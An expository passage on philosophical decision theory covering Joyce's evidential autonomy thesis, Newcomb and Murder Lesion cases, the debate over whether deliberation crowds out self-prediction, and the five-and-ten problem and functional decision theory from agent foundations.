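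Joyce links free updating to a libertarian view of free will, on which the lesion does not restrict what the chooser decides. Someone who updates this way raises her probability of shooting from 0.7 to 0.9 given the lesion, and from 0.1 to 0.3 given no lesion. Joyce links constrained updating to compatibilism, the view that an act can be free even though it has causes. A constrained deliberator thinks she is no exception, and that if she lacks the lesion, her probability of shooting is still 0.1, however inclined to shoot she feels.

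Joyce's tentative preference for constrained updating fits poorly with the 2007 paper, because a constrained deliberator lets old statistics limit what she believes about her own act. The autonomy thesis permits this, since the thesis is only that she *need* not follow the evidence. But if she is right to let the statistics limit her beliefs, then Jeffrey was right that background evidence can limit the probability of an act, and Joyce has to rely on the claim that someone can still make a choice within those limits.

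In the box problem, fixing q at 0.99 and q' at 0.01 keeps P(A) between 0.01 and 0.99. The values of p and p' get closer together as P(B) approaches 0 or 1, but the evidential rule still favours one-boxing unless P(B) is within about 0.00001 of 0 or 1. Someone who follows that rule and starts out undecided will grow more confident of one-boxing and stop at about 99 percent, where the two options have equal news value. Under the causal rule, two-boxing is always better by $1,000. The two rules therefore conflict on either method of updating, as Joyce's last step requires.

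### From a real decision to a counterexample

The evidential rule recommends one box only if p stays above p', and her freedom to revise P(A) does not guarantee that gap. Joyce puts the gap at risk when he introduces the autonomy thesis. He quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who holds that actions make statistical evidence about them irrelevant to the decision, and Huw Price, who says that free actions "are treated as probabilistically independent of everything except their effects". Joyce calls these claims "basically right". But if taking both boxes is independent of everything except its effects, then p equals p' and the evidential rule favours both boxes by $1,000, so there is no counterexample.

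In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) writes that Joyce's point "ultimately counts in favour of Evidentialism". He asks whether a correlation would survive if a random device made the choice. People the device assigned to smoke would carry Fisher's gene no more often than those it assigned not to, so someone who believes in the gene should ignore the correlation and smoke. A realistic predictor would also fail with random choices, so Price favours taking both boxes in that case. He recommends one-boxing only if the predictor is something like a seer, who would foresee even the device's choice.

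Price is willing to call the seer's correlation causal. A causal theorist can reply that the million is either there or not, whatever anyone calls the correlation. Price answers that causal theorists must then explain why causation, as they understand it, should guide choice. The old dispute about one-boxing therefore remains unresolved, but only for the seer, since Price's evidentialist already takes both boxes with an ordinary predictor.

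The philosopher Ellery Eells gets to the same result by way of self-knowledge. Let C be the gene, or the state of the brain that the predictor scanned. Eells assumes that C can affect a rational person's choice only through her beliefs and desires. If T is a full description of these, then, as Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument,

P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C)

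Once she knows T, learning about C would give her no further evidence about her act, so her act gives her no evidence about C or the prediction. This extends the tickle defence to people who feel no craving or other sign, because they still have beliefs and desires they can know about.

Skyrms objected that an evidential deliberator may never reach that point. If the correlation fades only as she becomes certain of her act, she can stall near one-boxing, much as the constrained deliberator does. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that a tie between the acts is no reason to stop deliberating. In his model, p and p' keep moving towards each other as she learns about her own motives, whatever the value of P(A). She may lean towards one-boxing for a while, but once the difference between p and p' falls below 0.001, two-boxing has the higher expected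 value, and she ends up certain of taking both boxes.

Causal theorists can reply to Price that the autonomy thesis is about how confident the chooser may be of each act. She can have that freedom and still regard either act as a sign of what the predictor did. Fusco recalls that Robert Stalnaker's first reaction to the problem was that a predictor could easily be right 90 percent of the time by forecasting that everyone would take both boxes. A forecast that never varies gives p = p', so the act would be no sign of the forecast. Fusco therefore requires the predictor to be accurate given each act. Joyce's free updater believes throughout that the predictor is accurate in this way, and the autonomy thesis gives her no reason to stop. Joyce would have done better to defend that thesis alone and not endorse the stronger claims of Pearl and Price.

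David Lewis raised much the same worry about self-knowledge against Eells that Schwarz raised about the tickle defence. Huttegger answers that, to compare the theories fairly, we should look at how well each one guides someone who can follow it. But even for such a person, the evidential rule ranks one-boxing first until the gap has nearly closed, so if she has to choose early, she will choose badly by the causal theorist's standards.

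The agreement also doesn't extend to every problem. Khan applies the model to Death in Damascus, in which a woman can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo at a small cost, and Death has probably foreseen where she will be. As in Murder Lesion, leaning towards either act makes the other look better, and a causal deliberator can end up undecided. An evidential deliberator who thinks Death equally reliable about both cities becomes certain that she will stay, on the version of the model that Khan finds plausible.

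Huttegger accepts that the correlation can also remain after the chooser has deliberated about the boxes, if she believes that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she does. She then thinks that something besides her own reasons is influencing her, and in his terms she does not see herself as acting "with integrity". Joyce needs cases like this for his counterexample, but they come close to Jeffrey's picture of a person finding out what she is already bound to do. However, the hidden influence can be very weak. If the gap between p and p' is still just over 0.001 when she finishes deliberating, the evidential rule favours one box, and such a slight influence hardly prevents her from making a choice.

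## Can an agent predict a choice while making it?

Jeffrey's complaint was about Newcomb problems, in which the chooser knows a great deal about how her acts and the states are correlated. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn object to the chooser having probabilities for her own acts in any decision, even a choice between red and white wine. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) distinguishes a weak thesis, that a person who is choosing is not certain which option she will take, from a strong thesis, that she has no probability for any of them. Jeffrey thought that old evidence fixes the chooser's act probabilities, and Joyce replied that she can revise them. If the strong thesis is true, she has no act probabilities to be fixed or revised.

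### A bet on one's own act

The strong thesis draws on a way of measuring belief that Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926. Suppose a bet pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and a woman would be equally willing to buy or sell it for 70 cents. Her betting rate is the price divided by the prize, or 0.7, and on Ramsey's approach, this is her probability of rain.

Now suppose that she is choosing a wine, and that white is worth $4 more to her than red. Someone offers her a bet on "I will have red" that costs $10 and pays $15. She can take the bet, drink the red and make $5, which is more than the $4 she gives up by not having white. If the bet costs $4 and pays $6, she can make only $2, so she declines it and drinks the white. The price is two-thirds of the prize in both cases, so if the bets measured her confidence, she would respond to both the same way. She is responding only to the profit. As Liu and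 Price explain, such a bet adds a reward to one of her options. Spohn published the argument in 1977, and the prices here come from Rabinowicz's reconstruction of it.

Levi extends the argument to a bet on white, the wine she prefers, with a prize of $10. At any price up to $10, taking the bet and drinking the white is at least as good for her as drinking the white without the bet, and better than drinking the red. She should therefore be willing to pay the full $10, which makes her betting rate 1. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will have white. But Levi also holds that an option she is certain not to take is not available to her. Her only available options would then be the ones decision theory recommends, so she could never use the theory to rule any of them out. Levi avoids this result by denying that she has probabilities for her options.

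### Joyce's replies

In the 2002 paper, Joyce agrees that ordinary bets cannot reveal act probabilities, but he concludes only that these probabilities are hard to measure, not that they are incoherent. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), supports him with an example. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying, and his confidence would drop. The bet would change the confidence it is supposed to measure, but he had that confidence before anyone offered him the bet.

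Rabinowicz describes a bet that would not interfere with the choice. The woman agrees to a price and a prize for a bet on red without knowing whether she will have to buy the bet or sell it. If she has no idea which, the agreement gives her no motive to favor either wine. Let x be her probability of having red, and let the prize be $10 and the price C. Buying the bet is then worth 10x − C to her, and selling it is worth C − 10x. If she judges the agreement by the worse of these two values, she will accept only when neither is negative, so C = 10x. If she accepts only at $3, her probability of having red is 0.3. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is rare, so the method has little practical use, but it still gives act probabilities some connection with betting.

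Another worry is that people who assign probabilities to their own acts will reason, "I am likely to do this, so I should." Joyce calls this "always fallacious" and says that his theory does not license it, because an act's utility is calculated without using the act's probability.

"Always" is too strong. In the blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Amanda Askell describes Bob, a rebel who enjoys defying predictions about himself. Expecting to do something gives Bob a reason not to do it, so he may never predict himself correctly, even though he is not mistaken about what he enjoys. Joyce qualified the claim in his 2009 talk, saying that information about what an agent is likely to do is relevant when it bears on what her acts would cause. In Murder Lesion, being likely to shoot is evidence of the lesion, and the lesion would make her miss. The formula for causal utility still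 does not include the probability of shooting, but it includes the probability of the lesion, which depends on the probability of shooting.

On Joyce's account, the probabilities a person assigns to her own acts help cause what she does, but they do nothing to justify it. They help cause it because she decides by becoming sure of her decision, and Efficacy makes her probability of doing an act equal to her probability of deciding on it. Joyce says that deliberation "mandates" prediction rather than crowding it out.

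Liu and Price point out a gap in this argument. Someone can be certain that she will do A if she decides to, without assigning any probability to her deciding to do it. Ramsey thought that conditional beliefs in general don't require a probability for their condition. Joyce's case for act probabilities therefore rests on his view that deciding is a change of belief, which Fernandes's objection puts in doubt.

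### Levi's rejoinder

Rabinowicz thinks Levi wrongly infers that someone willing to do two things together is willing to do one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow car may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he should not be willing to accelerate if he has any doubt that he will change lanes. Similarly, a woman may be willing to drink the white wine and pay $10 for the bet, but unwilling to pay $10 for it when she isn't sure which wine she will drink.

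Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replies that this doubt is misplaced. If one of the agent's options is to drink the white wine and take the bet, she must be sure that she will do both if she chooses to. To consider the bet on its own, she would have to treat the wine as something she is not now choosing, and Levi does not object to predictions about such things.

He also concedes that his argument does not show act probabilities to be incoherent. He claims only that they are useless in deliberation, unless they set fair betting rates, in which case they lead to the bad result described above. This is close to Joyce's view that act probabilities play no part in justifying a choice, and it leaves Joyce free to find another use for them.

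Levi does reach Jeffrey's conclusion about Newcomb problems, but by a different route. He takes the problem to specify how well the prediction indicates the choice, which is to say q and q'. To get from these to p and p', which the evidential rule needs, the chooser must add a probability for the prediction, and then

P(A) = q · P(B) + q' · (1 − P(B))

That gives her a probability of taking both boxes. Levi concludes that if she can't have such a probability, this is not a proper decision problem and does not bring causal decision theory into conflict with its rivals.

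But whoever sets the problem can supply p and p' directly. The evidential rule then favours one box without using P(A), and Levi accepts theories that calculate this way. The causal argument for two boxes doesn't need P(A) either. So the two rules would conflict even if Levi and Spohn were right about act probabilities.

### The case for act probabilities

Hájek calls Levi's thesis DARC, for "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences" (reflexive credences are a person's degrees of belief about what she will choose). He argues that a rational person can have such credences while she deliberates, and often must. Suppose that in the afternoon she thinks it 50 percent likely that she will order red wine with dinner. According to the thesis, this probability must vanish when she starts to deliberate and return when she finishes. She has learned nothing that would justify either change.

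If agents could not assign probabilities to their own acts while deliberating, they would also be unable to assign probabilities to some other events. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, when he is sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any probability he gave to her worrying would also be his probability of choosing Iraq, so while he deliberates he could have no opinion about whether she will worry. Game theorists use act probabilities too, in models where each player knows how likely everyone, herself included, is to make each move.

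Hájek replies to Levi that a rational person need not be certain that she will choose rationally, and that even if she is certain, she may still have to work out which option is best. Both are good replies, and the second explains why someone who trusts her own judgement would still deliberate.

Most of Hájek's arguments are about whether a deliberator can have these probabilities. In her reply, Katia Vavova introduces a different version of the thesis, that it is not rational for a deliberator to consider evidence about what she is likely to do. On this version, someone could have a probability of ordering red and still be wrong to use it in choosing.

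### How much of the dispute is about words?

Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi mostly disagree about words. Joyce counts an intention as partly a belief about what one will do, so forming an intention is a way of predicting one's act. Levi and Ramsey separate intentions from beliefs, because they think a belief must be responsive to evidence and a person acquires a belief about her act only after she has formed the intention. Levi can still agree with Joyce that a deliberator forms intentions. Joyce can also accept that she does not infer her choice from past evidence, since both deny that such evidence governs a present choice.

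In *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price explain this agreement with an idea from the philosopher Richard Moran. A person asked whether she believes it is raining normally considers the weather, not her own mind. Likewise, a person asked what she is going to do now considers what is worth doing, and she learns what she will do from her answer. Liu and Price use this idea to defend a core of Levi's thesis, and they therefore find Joyce's evidential autonomy thesis too weak. Joyce says that a deliberator *need not* follow the evidence about her own act, while they hold that she can't follow it while she is deliberating.

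These views disagree about Murder Lesion, so the dispute is more than verbal. An agent who ignores all evidence about whether she will shoot keeps her initial preference for shooting, while Joyce's deliberator treats her own leaning as evidence of the lesion and ends up indifferent. On Levi's view, she should evaluate shooting using the probability of the lesion given that she shoots, which is 0.75. Shooting then has a value of 10 − 20 × 0.75 = −5, so she should refrain. Liu and Price can accept part of Joyce's answer, since they allow a half-formed intention to be evidence about what someone will do. But constrained updating, which Joyce prefers, also relies on statistics about how often people with the lesion shoot, and Liu and Price think she should set these aside as prior evidence about her choice.

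The weak thesis is also a substantive claim, and Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper, gives reasons to reject it. She argues that a person has something to decide when the outcome depends on their decision, whether or not they are certain of it. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30 percent chance of a fatal illness and no way to change it. The outcome is uncertain, but there is nothing to decide. Suppose instead that a woman is wondering whether to adopt a child. Her best friend is sure that she will, and she trusts her friend's judgement completely. She can be certain that she will adopt and still not have decided, because she does not yet see her reasons in the way her friend expects her to. Coming to see them that way gives her no cause to doubt the prediction.

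Levi would say that not adopting is no longer a serious possibility for this woman. That may be true in his sense, but she still has to make up her mind, and what happens depends on what she decides. If she can make a decision while certain of what it will be, then showing that the woman with the boxes could foresee what she will choose would not be enough to show that she has no choice.

### A program that can prove what it will do

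People are rarely certain of a choice before they make it, but a program that can read its own source code may be able to prove what it will do. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of reasoning and choice in artificial agents, has a puzzle about this called the five-and-ten problem, which comes from a theorem of mathematical logic. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss it in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

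A program has to take either $5 or $10, and its task is to get as much money as possible. It searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if the program takes the $5 it gets x, and if it takes the $10 it gets y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Now consider this statement:

P: if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0.

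In logic, an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. Suppose the program finds a proof of P. It then takes the $5 and gets $5, which makes the first half of P true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well. So if P is provable, it is true, and the program can prove this by reasoning about its own code. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Given enough time, the program therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

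Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious counterfactual. The statement that taking the $10 would yield nothing is only vacuously true, because the program does not take the $10. Relying on the statement also keeps the program from correcting it, since a program that never takes the $10 never sees what it would have got.

Simple remedies do not work reliably. If the program looks for short proofs first, it can still find spurious ones, because these can be short too and don't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict. Making the program uncertain about its situation may not help either. If it assigns a 95 percent probability to facing the five-and-ten problem, it can make the same mistake when reasoning about that case.

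Another remedy is nicknamed "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing the options, the program looks for a proof that it will not take the $10, and takes the $10 if it finds one. It then does the same for the $5. The program's action would make the conclusion of any such proof false, so if its logic proves only truths, it will never find one. This also rules out a proof of P. The program can easily prove that it gets $10 if it takes the $10. Together with P, this would imply that it does not take the $10, and the program would then take it.

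*Embedded Agency* has a version of this rule for agents that use probabilities, in which an agent that is too sure of its action takes a different one. The agent then tries every option occasionally and can learn what each one leads to. But an act that nobody could have predicted may have different results from the same act when it is predictable. A guard who steals once, unexpectedly, may get away with it, but an employer will not hire an applicant he can foresee would steal routinely.

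Both this rule and Joyce's autonomy thesis prevent a prior prediction from settling what the agent does, but in opposite ways. Joyce's chooser ends up with a belief that makes itself true, so she can finish deliberating certain that she will take both boxes. The program has to falsify any firm prediction about itself, as Bob does, so it can't have one before it acts. Under the rule, the program can never rule out any of its own options, which is what Levi's weak thesis requires.

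Joyce's chooser also does not need the rule to avoid the mistake about the $10, because she follows the causal rule and believes that taking the $10 would get her $10. A program would need some source for such beliefs. That is hard to provide when its act follows logically from its code, because it would then need beliefs about what would happen if it did something logically impossible.

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, faces the same difficulty. Like Joyce, they treat Newcomb problems as real decisions, but they recommend taking one box. On their theory, an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever something carries it out. If the predictor worked by running a model of her procedure, her choice of one box would also settle what the model does. Each option then gets the same score as under the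 evidential rule, but the theory differs from that rule in the case of Fisher's gene. There the agent should smoke, because the gene does not carry out her decision procedure.

Joyce holds the contents of the box fixed, while Yudkowsky and Soares let them vary with the choice. To apply their theory, an agent has to work out what would follow if her procedure gave an output that it does not give. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general account of how to do this.
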